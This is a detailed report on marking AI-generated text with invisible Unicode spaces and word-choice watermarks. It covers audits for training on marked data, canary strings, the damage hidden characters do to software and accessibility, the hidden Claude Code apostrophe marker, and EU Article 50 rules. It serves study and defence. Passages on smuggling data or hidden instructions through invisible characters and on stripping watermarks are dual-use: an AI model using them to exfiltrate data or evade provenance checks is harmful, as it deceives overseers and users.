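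The 35 remaining pages also probably differ from the 15 removed. Marked pages come from cooperative providers and from publishers who didn't alter the text, while the unmarked ones include spam from people who removed the mark. A developer who drops only marked pages may therefore lose the higher-quality machine-written text. A quality filter would catch some of the spam.

A pipeline could catch some unmarked machine-written pages by looking at whole sites. If most articles on a site are marked, the others may well be machine-written too, perhaps with a different model. But this works badly for marks lost during publishing, because a site's software usually treats all its pages alike and so tends to keep every mark or none.

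### Testing whether a model learned from marked text

A developer can search the final dataset for marked pages that were not removed. Outsiders don't have that option, so Li and colleagues designed an audit for them that uses only the model's answers.

Each mark in this scheme has eight groups of four invisible characters. The first five groups are the cue and the last three are the reply. An author hides most of the cue between the words of one part of a document, and the rest of the cue, along with the reply, in the next part. After fine-tuning, the auditor gives the model text containing the full cue and checks whether the reply's twelve characters appear in order in the model's continuation.

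To guard against a chance match, the author first receives a set of random marks and publishes only one. The auditor then tests the model on all of them. If the model never trained on the documents, each mark is equally likely to rank first, so with 100 marks the published one ranks first by chance in at most 1% of audits. In practice, the models never produced the reply to an unpublished mark in more than 100,000 prompts.

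They produced the published replies often. With at least 50 marked documents, Li and colleagues calculate that the chance of missing the training is far below 0.1%. The hardest case was Mistral 7B on blog posts:

```
30 marked documents, 6.0% success per prompt:   (1 − 0.060)^30  =  16%
50 marked documents, 43.1% success per prompt:  (1 − 0.431)^50  =  less than 1 in a trillion
```

The first line contradicts the paper's statement that, with 30 documents, the chance of a miss was under 1% for every model and dataset. The second line is too optimistic as well, because it assumes that each prompt is an independent try. For 40 marked news articles, the same formula gives Mistral a miss rate of about 1 in 10²⁵, yet one of the five marks in that test never produced a reply. Across all 30 combinations of mark, model and dataset, the audit succeeded 29 times (96.7%), which is the safer guide to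 how it would perform.

Adding more unmarked documents to the training set did not steadily weaken the effect, even when marked documents made up only 0.25% of the set. Using 50 different marks at once made the replies more frequent. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger and newer model, showed the same trend.

These results come from fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, over three passes through the documents. Li and colleagues do not claim that the audit works for pretraining, where a marked page might appear once among trillions of tokens. Chat websites can also drop some of the characters. When asked to repeat the 130 invisible characters, DeepSeek's website returned them all but ChatGPT's returned only 32, so an auditor would have to choose the characters carefully.

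Whitemark doesn't support such an audit. Every provider that used it would write the same character in every gap, so a model that produced U+2004 would show that it had trained on marked text from somewhere, but not whose. (Statistical watermarks can also leave traces in a model that trains on them.)

### Canary strings and whether developers honour them

Some documents already carry marks so that developers can leave them out of training data. One such mark is the canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Researchers who publish a benchmark (a set of test questions for comparing models) put the string in every file, and developers are supposed to search for it and drop those files. A model trained on them could memorise the answers and score too well. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, made canary strings popular, and benchmarks still include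 them. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of calculations in medical physics, has one in every item.

The record is mixed. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 could both reproduce BIG-bench's string. GPT-4 also reproduced large pieces of code from 4 of the 19 tests that someone tried. A year later, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* showed that Gemini 3 Pro reliably reproduced the string, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it too.

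A model that can reproduce the string must have trained on at least one text that contained it. That text may not have been a test, because people also quote the string in discussions. Reproducing the tests' code, as GPT-4 did, is much stronger evidence that the filter failed or that nobody used one.

Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company's policy is to search for the test questions themselves rather than filter on canary strings. In a comment on *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Orr argued that this method is stronger because it catches questions copied without the string, but he added that he would do both. The post considers Google's method weaker because it can't exclude benchmarks that Google didn't think of. Each method would catch some material that the other misses.

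Anthropic filters on the canary strings, but some test material still got into its training data. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes dropping documents that contain either of two well-known canaries, as well as documents that closely match test questions. Even so, on a competition problem that asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, the model once derived 27,903/32,768 and then gave the correct answer, 237, which is unrelated to that fraction. Anthropic found rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data, and attributes some of what its filters missed to differences in formatting.

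Anthropic asks people who write tests to add canaries to them, and people who run the tests to add canaries to the models' responses, which is close to a proposal for marking model output. It had already started doing something similar. Willison quotes the Claude 4 system card, which describes how the company puts canary strings in the transcripts it publishes. Claude Opus 4 had absorbed details from an earlier paper about AI deception, and the strings make it easier to keep such material out of later training.

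Developers have a better reason to look for a whitespace mark than for a canary, because training on marked web text may make their next model worse, whereas ignoring a canary can make their test scores look better. However, dropping marked pages could remove 15% of a corpus, far more than the tiny part lost by dropping benchmark files. A company that fears falling behind may not want to give up that much text on uncertain evidence.

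Canaries also let outsiders catch a developer who ignores them, by asking the model to recite the string. Whitemark has no equivalent, but a provider that wanted to know whether competitors respected its marks could add cue-and-reply pairs to some pages on its own website. It is unknown whether this method works in pretraining.

*MedPhysBench* evidently doesn't rely on cooperation alone. It generates its 1,200 final test items from a secret key and runs the test for other developers on request. If the items leak, a new key produces a new set.

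## What the mark breaks for readers, programs and privacy

A training pipeline can replace the special spaces with ordinary ones once it has read the mark, but everyone else who handles the text has to work with the special ones, usually without knowing they are there.

### Code, data and search

Programs compare characters by their numbers, so two phrases that look the same to a person can be different to a computer:

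```python
page = "The cat sat.".replace(" ", "\u2004")

"cat sat" in page         # False
page == "The cat sat."    # False
len(page.split(" "))      # 1 word
len(page.split())         # 3 words
```

The last two lines are both common ways to count words. They give different counts because only `split()` without an argument treats U+2004 as a gap. A web form that used the other method would count a marked 500-word paragraph as one word.

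In code and data files, the damage depends on the format. Suppose that a chatbot leaves out the backticks that would have told the marking program to skip a snippet, and a user pastes the result into a file or a terminal:

| Pasted text | Effect of U+2004 in every gap |
|---|---|
| Python code | Python refuses to run it and names the character |
| Shell command, such as `git status` | The shell looks for a program called "git status" and finds none |
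| JavaScript code | It runs, but any quoted text contains the odd spaces |
| YAML settings file | The settings become one long piece of text |
| Table of customers | It loads, but names no longer match other tables |

The Python and shell errors are a nuisance, but they appear at once. Goedecke (2026) also reports in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that Visual Studio Code sometimes flags some or all of the spaces in text pasted from ChatGPT.

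Silent failures are worse. In YAML, a common format for settings, `debug: false` is a setting only if ordinary white space follows the colon. If U+2004 follows it instead, the parser reads the whole line as text and reports no error. The problem appears later, in whichever program needed the setting.

Marking can also create duplicate customer records. If a sales team has a chatbot tidy its customer list, a database that rejects duplicate names will accept "Anna Schmidt" twice, once with each kind of space. Software that looks for near matches would still catch the duplicate, because the two versions score 0.97 on the Jaro–Winkler scale, which runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Hellmeier and colleagues used the same scale to compare whole Wikipedia articles before and after marking. Innamark scored 0.931 with a long message, the best of their ten methods.

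Text messages can become more expensive. The basic SMS alphabet allows 160 characters in a message but doesn't include the special space U+2004. One such space switches the message to an encoding with room for only 70 characters, or 67 in each part of a longer message. A clinic's 150-character appointment reminder would then be charged as three messages, unless the SMS service replaced the space first.

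Nobody seems to have counted how often such failures happen. *Anyone else dealing with hidden Unicode characters in AI generated text?* (2026), a post on a chip maker's forum, describes parsing errors and failed search-and-replace after pasting chatbot text. It doesn't specify which characters or programs were involved, and it recommends a cleaning tool, so it may be an advertisement.

Providers should therefore leave text messages, code and data unmarked, and let programmers switch the mark off. Programs that receive text from strangers can store the original but convert special spaces to ordinary ones when searching and comparing. They ought to do this anyway, because people also paste no-break spaces from web pages.

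### Line breaks and fonts

Whitemark leaves most line breaks where they were, because a line can end after U+2004 as it can after an ordinary space. But it can interfere with justified text. A browser straightens the right edge of a paragraph by stretching the gaps between words, and CSS, the web's styling standard, doesn't count fixed-width spaces such as U+2004 as word separators. Because Whitemark replaces every gap, the browser may have nothing to stretch, which would leave the edge ragged. The same applies to Innamark, so justification may not hide its uneven gaps on a web page.

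Innamark also moves line breaks, because its digit 2 is the narrow no-break space, which keeps the words on either side of it on one line. These are the digits for one copy of "John":

```
separator   tag    J      o      h      n
    S       0000   2201   3321   0221   2321
```

Seven of the 21 gaps contain a 2, so a third of the gaps in the text prevent a line break. Twice in each copy, two of these gaps in a row keep three words together. On a phone, three long words can fill half a line, and if they don't fit, they all move to the next line and leave empty space at the end of the line above.

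The narrow no-break space is hard to replace because Innamark already uses all five spaces that passed its tests. Dropping it would leave three digits instead of four. Five gaps would then give only 243 combinations, too few for the 256 values of a byte, so each byte would need six gaps and "John" would take 31 gaps instead of 21. A provider that used model numbers instead of names could skip every number whose encoding contains a 2, the digit that the narrow no-break space represents. That would leave 6,561 of the 65,536 two-byte numbers, which is plenty.

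Fonts cause less predictable problems. Hellmeier and colleagues warn that a mark may become noticeable in a font that lacks its characters. Software usually takes a missing character from another font, where the space may have a different width, or shows a box. An invisible character can also change how the characters next to it appear. When Language Log hid tag characters between two square brackets as a demonstration, one reader saw the brackets at different heights on a Mac, and the effect varied with the font. A provider can test the common fonts, but not every font its customers will choose.

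A more obvious fault appears when a program guesses the wrong encoding. Plain English text without curly quotes or accents survives this mistake, because nearly all encodings agree on ASCII. Marked text does not. Read as Windows-1252, an old encoding that some Windows programs still assume, the three bytes of U+2004 become three visible characters:

```
Theâ€„catâ€„sat.
```

This makes the text very hard to read, though reopening the file as UTF-8 repairs it.

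### Screen readers and translation

The effect on blind readers could be the most serious, but it is untested. Hellmeier and colleagues say that screen readers and automatic translation raise accessibility concerns, which they leave to future research. Sato and colleagues marked the output of a translation model but did not test how marked text is translated.

A screen reader passes text to a speech program, which has to decide where each word ends. If the program doesn't treat U+2004 as a space, it might run words together or announce an unknown symbol in every gap, which would make the page unusable. A braille display could have similar trouble. Many programs probably handle the character correctly, since it has long been part of Unicode, but a provider shouldn't mark millions of pages on that assumption.

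In an inexpensive test, a few people who use screen readers every day could listen to the same page with and without the mark, in each of the main programs and in several languages. Until somebody does this, it is safer to mark text only when a user copies it. That would protect people who read the chatbot's answers, but not people who read web pages made from them.

The mark may also disrupt translation software. Professional translators use programs that store translated sentences and offer the translations again when the same sentence returns. If the program compares characters exactly, a marked sentence won't match its unmarked copy, and the translator may have to check or pay for work already done. A translation model may also receive unusual tokens between all the words, unless its tokenizer merges the marked spaces with ordinary ones. Both problems disappear if the software first converts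 the marked spaces to ordinary ones.

### Size and tokens

Whitemark adds about 2,000 bytes to a 1,000-word article of 6,000 bytes. Web servers usually compress pages before sending them, which should remove much of the increase because the same three bytes repeat.

The marks can increase memory use more than storage. Python keeps plain English text in memory at one byte per character, but a single U+2004 makes it use two bytes for every character in that piece of text. The 6,000-character article then takes 12,000 bytes, whether it contains one mark or 999. This matters only to programs that hold a lot of text in memory at once.

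The added tokens matter more than the added file size, because companies charge by the token and models can process only a limited number at once. Hellmeier and colleagues measured file size but did not count tokens. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the same article would probably grow from about 1,300 tokens to about 3,300, in the middle of the range estimated earlier. The tokenizer most likely uses two tokens for each U+2004, one for the first two bytes, which many punctuation marks share, and one for the third. The total may be somewhat higher, because some words also split into more tokens when the ordinary space before them is replaced.

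If the provider adds the mark after the model has finished writing, the extra tokens are used only when someone later gives the text to a model. Someone who pastes a marked 10,000-word report into a chatbot may use 20,000 tokens on spaces, unless the chatbot's software converts them to ordinary ones first.

### Marks that identify a user

Unlike a presence mark, which is the same for everyone, a payload can differ for each account. Four bytes are enough to number 4.3 billion accounts, and Innamark can hide four bytes in the 21 gaps between 22 words. Any passage of that length could therefore contain a user's account number.

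An employee might ask a chatbot to polish an anonymous complaint about a manager. If the spaces encode an account number, the provider can work out who sent the complaint, and a court might order it to. Even without the provider's help, the employer, or anyone else with the public decoder, could link the complaint to a report the employee had signed if both contained the same number.

Numbering each conversation instead of each account would prevent most of these comparisons, but the provider could still identify the user because it probably has records of who held which conversation. The safest payload identifies only the model. Keeping model output out of training data requires no other information.

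Two outsiders with separate accounts can check such a promise by asking the same model for a long text and comparing the spaces. A presence mark puts the same character in every gap, so any variation between the two texts would be suspicious. This kind of check is harder for a watermark based on word choice when only the provider has the key. Anthropic promises in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that its watermark can't be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat, and most users have to trust the company on this.

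### The apostrophe in Claude Code

Similar secret marking has already caused a scandal, although the marked text was sent to a model rather than written by one. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, can read files and run commands on a user's computer. In June 2026 a web developer called Thereallo published code from version 2.1.196 of the tool in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). The code made small changes to one sentence of the system prompt, "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

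The code acted only when the user had set Claude Code to send its requests somewhere other than Anthropic's own address. Companies do this for internal gateways, and resellers do it to share accounts. The program checked that address against a list of domains and a list of AI laboratories' names, and chose the apostrophe in "Today's" accordingly:

| Address | Apostrophe |
|---|---|
| No match | U+0027, the ordinary one |
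| A listed domain | U+2019 |
| A laboratory's name | U+02BC |
| Both | U+02B9 |

If the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, the program also wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. Four apostrophes and two date formats give eight combinations, or three bits. The domain list named companies such as Baidu and various resellers. It also contained the bare ending "cn", which matched every .cn address.

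Three bits describe only a category of user, but the published code also put the user's email address in the same prompt when the program had one, so the category could be linked to a person. The prompt was probably a convenient place for the signal because a reseller's server can drop data it doesn't recognise but has to pass on the prompt to get an answer.

Thereallo's computer did not meet the conditions, so the post infers the marking from the program's code and not from an observed marked request. However, a second user and an Anthropic employee supported the finding. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed the feature first and traced it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, whose release notes did not mention it.

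Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X that the code was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the code, and would do so in the next day's release. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, reports that Anthropic removed it quickly but did not immediately answer a request for comment. According to Malwarebytes, the company had still not published a detailed explanation several days later.

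Anthropic was trying to solve a real problem. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. All three names were on the list in the code. Thereallo accepted that such signals are useful and did not call the feature malicious, but argued that a documented data field would have served the same purpose openly. Changing the address or the time zone also easily defeated the hidden version, so it would mainly catch ordinary developers with unusual set-ups.

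The damage to trust is hard to measure. Thereallo wrote that hiding the signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* describes a milder consensus on a Reddit forum for Claude users, who found it "reasonable, if sneaky".

Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code at work from 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes an internal notice that gave "back-door risks" as the reason. Alibaba owns the newspaper that published this article, but AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) also reports the ban, citing a person familiar with the order. Alibaba had other reasons to drop the tool, because Anthropic had accused it of distillation and Anthropic's terms don't allow use in China.

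### Filters against hidden instructions

Filters that remove hidden instructions often remove labels too, and better design can only partly fix this. Language Log quotes a warning that invisible text can also carry passwords and other secrets out of a chatbot, which gives programmers another reason to strip it. WordPress, a popular publishing system, seemed to strip tag characters from the text it stored, according to the same Language Log post.

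A filter that deletes only invisible characters would leave U+2004 in place, but a stricter one that applies NFKC or accepts only a short list of approved characters would erase it. Such strictness is somewhat justified, because a malicious program could use a mixture of spaces to smuggle data out of a company.

A filter could distinguish a label from smuggled data by checking whether the spaces vary. If every space in a passage is U+2004, they show only that the text is marked. A mixture of spaces can hold a message, so the filter would replace it with ordinary spaces. This would preserve Whitemark and remove Innamark. It would also remove hidden account numbers, and readers might welcome that.

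But few security teams will write such an exception, because it helps model developers and does nothing for the company that runs the filter. A system that needs both protection and the label can read the mark before cleaning the text, as a training pipeline does. Anyone who sends text to a model should clean it regardless, because losing a label is much less serious than letting a hidden instruction through.

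### Announcing the mark or keeping it secret

Announcing the mark makes it easier to remove, because people then know which character to replace, and somebody will soon publish a web page that does it. Goedecke thinks text watermarks depend on obscurity, and doubts that this is compatible with the EU's call for marking methods that work across companies, since providers would have to publish those methods.

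But secrecy doesn't last long. The Claude Code marker stayed secret for about three months, even though its makers had scrambled the lists in the program. The narrow no-break spaces in ChatGPT's answers were visible to anyone with a suitable editor, and Rumi reported them four days after OpenAI released the models. A secret U+2004 in every gap would be even easier to see in such an editor.

Once people discover a secret mark, they also become suspicious of other odd characters. Goedecke treats the Claude Code marker as evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes mark their models' output with look-alike characters, but concedes that OpenAI's explanation, that the characters were a quirk, may be true. Accidental no-break spaces then look like tracking, and a provider that has stopped marking its output will find it hard to convince anyone that it has.

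Keeping the mark secret would defeat its purpose for training data, because other developers can't look for a character they don't know about. Disclosing it makes deliberate removal easier, but this does fairly little harm because a training filter is still useful if it misses some marked text. Disclosure would do much more harm to a provider that wanted to catch cheating students.

Readers may object to a mark even when a company discloses it. Anthropic's first announcement of its text watermark, in August 2026, did not explain how the method worked. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, had guessed that the company would hide invisible characters, and objected strongly on learning that the watermark was in the choice of words. The company's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, explains the limits of the mark, but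 the detector is available only to some business customers and to approved organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers.

A whitespace mark doesn't allow this halfway position, because naming the character lets everyone detect and remove the mark. But it also lets users inspect their own text, see that every gap is the same, and remove the mark before it breaks something.

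## Choosing between hidden characters and a watermark in the wording

A watermark in the wording doesn't depend on the spaces, so it survives tidying the spaces or retyping the text. Its drawbacks for keeping model output out of training data are that it needs a longer text than a whitespace mark does, and that outside developers usually can't detect it because the provider keeps the key secret. EU rules have nonetheless pushed the large providers towards it since August 2026.

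### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the best-known version, which is the KGW watermark from the robustness tests discussed earlier. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a score for how well it would continue the text. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The watermarking software changes the scores just before the draw:

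1. It computes a hash of the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator picks a share γ of the vocabulary as the "green list" for this position. All other tokens are red.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

With δ = 2, the odds of each green token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If two words suit a sentence equally well and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But a red word that the model would otherwise pick 99.9% of the time is still picked 99.3% of the time. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices between words that fit about equally well.

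The detector doesn't need the model. It cuts the text into tokens, rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists should hit green about γT times in T tokens. The score z measures how far the actual count G exceeds that, in standard deviations. One of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples has 28 green tokens out of 36, with a quarter of the vocabulary on each list:

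```
z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))
  = (28 − 0.25 × 36) / √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75)
  = 19 / 2.60
  = 7.3
```

The paper reports a z-score of 7.4 and a 6 in 100 trillion probability of such a result by chance. That probability comes from a bell-curve approximation, which is poor so far from the average. An exact binomial calculation gives about 1 in 20 billion, which is still negligible for a single text.

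Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest reporting a watermark when z exceeds 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. That rate is low for a teacher checking thirty essays, but a developer who scanned ten billion unmarked pages would get about 300,000 false positives. The rate could be higher in practice, because the formula assumes that tokens are independent, and real writing repeats phrases.

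In the main sensitivity test, a 1.3-billion-parameter model continued news articles for 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% of them passed the threshold. Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised. The text was tested unaltered, so these are best-case figures, as Sato and colleagues' were for Whitemark.

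The same averages show how length and editing affect the score. With 79.75% of tokens green, z equals about 0.6 × √T, so a typical text needs about 45 tokens to reach 4. Now suppose that an editor replaces 30% of the tokens in a 200-token text at random. Each test involves a token and the one before it, so it stays valid only if both survive:

```
Tests still valid:   0.7 × 0.7             = 49%
Score:               0.595 × 0.49 × √200   = 4.1
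```

The average edited text would still just pass the detection threshold. A longer text can withstand more edits. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if all 1,000 tokens of a text are green, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves a score of about 6.3.

### Choosing words by tournament

The green list makes some words more likely than they were under the model's own probabilities. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this on average by choosing each token through a tournament. The software draws candidates from the model's probabilities, sometimes with repeats. A three-round tournament starts with eight. In each round, the secret key and the last few words of the text determine a random-looking 0 or 1 for every possible token. The candidates compete in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and ties are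 broken at random. The winners advance to the next round, which uses new zeros and ones, and the final winner becomes the next token. The detector uses the key to recompute the zeros and ones for the published words, which average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text.

A single round with two candidates shows why the tournament preserves the model's preferences. Suppose that the model wants "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%:

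```
"overcast" has 1, "grey" has 0:   overcast wins unless both draws are grey   1 − 0.4²  = 84%
"overcast" has 0, "grey" has 1:   overcast wins only if both draws are it    0.6²      = 36%
Both have the same number:        chance decides                                       = 60%

Average over all keys:            ¼ × 84% + ¼ × 36% + ½ × 60%                          = 60%
```

However, the provider normally uses one key, so the software always favours the same candidate after the same few words. A reader of one answer can't notice this, because the preference changes with every new context. The preference could matter more in a corpus of millions of answers, where a model can learn it.

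Anthropic says Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It compares the method to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is the same for the players, but someone with the list of moves can check it against pi.

Gruber wrote in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* that a tool should give him the best words it can find and not "corrupt its output for the sake of watermarking". But a chatbot without a watermark also uses a random number to choose between closely matched words. The evidence on quality also favours Anthropic, although it comes from companies that use the method. Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's answers and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up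 and thumbs-down ratings.

### Where a watermark in the wording fails

A watermark in the wording is possible only where the model has a choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's most famous work, in which only "Mathematica" is right after "Principia". The one-round tournament raises the average of the zeros and ones from 0.5 to 0.62 when the most likely word has a probability of 60%, but only to 0.505 when it has a probability of 99%. Factual summaries, standard legal clauses and program code therefore carry less of the watermark than essays. A whitespace mark does not depend on the wording, so it works as well in a list of capital cities as in a poem.

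Watermarks in the wording are also unreliable in short texts. The EU's code of practice treats 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, as the shortest length at which current methods work with even basic reliability. Many product descriptions and forum replies are shorter than that, but the space character U+2004 can mark a text of only two words.

Paraphrasing by a program or a human editor usually removes both kinds of mark. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, but adds that people might then no longer call the text AI-generated.

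The biggest obstacle to filtering training data with a watermark in the wording is that detecting it requires a key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a provider can publish everything the detector needs, which would let anyone filter for the watermark. But a forger could then write a text full of the words the watermark favors, and an evader could check which words to change. Most providers therefore have reason to keep the key secret, and without it the text looks ordinary. Outsiders must then rely on the provider's own detector, which Phan and colleagues call a trust bottleneck. They mention recent work with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a provider prove that it ran the detector correctly without revealing the key.

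If a provider changes the key or tokenizer used for its wording watermark, it must keep the earlier versions for as long as people want to check text generated with them. A crawl contains pages from many years, so a detector for training data would have to try several keys for each provider. Hidden characters avoid this problem because a character such as U+2004 will have the same code point in twenty years.

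### Traces in a model that trained on watermarked text

A developer can remove a whitespace mark from training data with one find-and-replace, but a watermark in the wording stays in the text and can pass into a model trained on it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues call this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024).

In one study, researchers fine-tuned a model on instructions and answers that another model had written with a watermark, then tested whether the fine-tuned model also favoured the words that the watermark favours. A model can learn this preference as it learns any other habit of style, because under a fixed key the watermark always favours the same words in the same context. With access to the fine-tuned model's weights, the researchers could detect the effect even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. The probability of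 such a result by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

The test gains its power from volume. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green, and a model that trained on watermarked text writes 51% green tokens instead of 50%. No single page would look unusual, but the score grows with the amount of text:

```
500 tokens:      z = 2 × 0.01 × √500      = 0.4
40,000 tokens:   z = 2 × 0.01 × √40,000   = 4
```

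In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander and colleagues extended the idea to pretraining. They had a watermarked model rephrase the questions of several benchmarks, then pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens that included some of those questions. They could detect the contamination once it was large enough to improve the scores. On one set of school science questions, when the score rose by 5%, a watermark signal as strong as the one they found would arise by chance only 1 time in 1,000. The models were small, and the researchers chose the text and repeated it, so watermarked web pages scattered through a corpus of trillions of tokens would probably leave a fainter trace.

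A developer can hide the trace that a watermark leaves in a model trained on watermarked text. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed inherited watermarks either by targeted paraphrasing of the training text or by cancelling the learned preference while the trained model generated text. Phan and colleagues add that later fine-tuning or merging with another model can weaken the signal.

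Radioactivity helps a provider whose competitors train on its output without permission, as Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing. Whitemark offers nothing comparable. For a developer who only wants clean data, radioactivity is a small nuisance. Watermarked pages that a filter misses may leave a trace in the new model, whose output might then score slightly above average on another company's detector. Radioactivity does not help the developer find those pages before training.

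### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output "in a machine-readable format" and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, records the Act's publication on 12 July 2024 and that of an amending regulation, 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026.

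The duty began on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply. That period is over, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Text from before 2 August needs no mark, and the machine-written pages already on the web will stay as they are.

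A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The European Commission (2026) gives these figures in its guidelines of 20 July, which also define text as characters or numbers in a sequence that people can read and understand.

The guidelines leave out a good deal of text:

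| Output | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| Article, essay or summary | Yes |
| Paraphrase that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Spelling and grammar corrections | No |
| Translation | No |
| Program code, including comments that form part of it | No |
| Single words, image captions and interface labels | No |
| Data that passes only between machines | No |

Several of these exclusions cover text that a whitespace mark can damage, such as code and settings files. Others exempt text that a training filter needs to catch. A machine-translated web page can legally reach the crawler unmarked, although for training purposes it is model output. The same is presumably true of text that a developer generates for its own training runs, if no person is meant to read it.

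The European Commission's guidelines also affect what information a mark should carry. Article 50(2) concerns how a text was produced, not who produced it, and the Commission writes that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Under that rule, the hidden spaces could encode a model number but not an account number.

Rules elsewhere add little for plain text. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible notice on generated text in many services and an implicit label in the metadata of generated files, but both are lost when someone copies only the paragraphs.

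### What the Code of Practice adds for plain text

Article 50 does not name a technique, but the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) does. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports that the European Commission and the AI Board accept the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that doesn't sign can use other methods, but the Commission expects it to explain them, for instance by analysing where they differ from the Code. The Commission also warns that such a provider may face more requests for information.

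The Code distinguishes text in a container, such as a PDF, a Word document or an HTML file, from "free-form text", such as the words in a chat window. Container text needs both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text has nowhere to put metadata, so it needs only the watermark. The requirement starts at 200 tokens. Signatories must also provide a free detector, though small providers may charge for heavy use.

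Under the Code, a signatory may restrict access to its watermark detector for free-form text to verified experts, because the results can be unreliable and mislead people. The Code's examples of these experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, but not competing AI companies that want to filter their training data. The Code allows such restrictions only until better detectors become standard, but it sets no date.

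Some people would instead conclude from these concessions that the law should leave out plain text altogether. Gruber's objections make up most of their case. Plain text is only a sequence of characters. Hidden characters change character counts and get copied with quotations into other people's prose, while biasing the wording interferes with the writing and will produce false positives. If the company explains the mark, people can remove it, but if it doesn't, nobody else can check for it. They could add that the law requires marks to be robust, and no mark in plain text is robust against paraphrasing.

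The legislature nevertheless included text by name, and the feasibility clause lowers the standard for difficult content without exempting it. Leaving out plain text would exclude the medium where the training-data problem mainly occurs. The objections are more convincing as reasons not to accuse someone based on a detector's result, and the law does not require anyone to make such an accusation.

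### Whether a whitespace mark could comply

A whitespace mark meets part of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act better than Anthropic's watermark does. Software can find the mark instantly, and if the character is published, the same check works on text from every company that uses it. In its guidelines, the European Commission prefers detection that any third party can build and that ideally runs on the user's own device. A whitespace mark meets both preferences because one line of Python can detect it.

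Robustness is where it would probably fail. Bontcheva and colleagues list ordinary operations that marks should withstand, as far as this is technically feasible. Here is how the two kinds of mark cope with the ones that apply to text:

| Operation in the Code's list | Whitespace mark | Watermark in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing some words | Survives | Weaker |
| Look-alike characters | Lost if the spaces change | Weaker, unless the detector restores the letters |
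| Inserted or deleted characters | Mostly survives | Weaker |
| Change of file format | Depends on the program | Survives |
| Screenshot, or printing and scanning | Lost | Survives if the software reads the words correctly |
| Paraphrase | Lost | Mostly lost |
| Translation into another language and back | Lost | Mostly lost |

Neither column shows impressive results, but the Code also defines a watermark as something difficult to separate from the content, and find-and-replace can remove U+2004 from a text in a second. The Code allows a provider to try to prove that its whitespace mark performs as well as the recommended methods. That would be hard, because the law refers to the state of the art and a sturdier method is already in commercial use. A whitespace mark alone would therefore very likely not be enough for a large chatbot.

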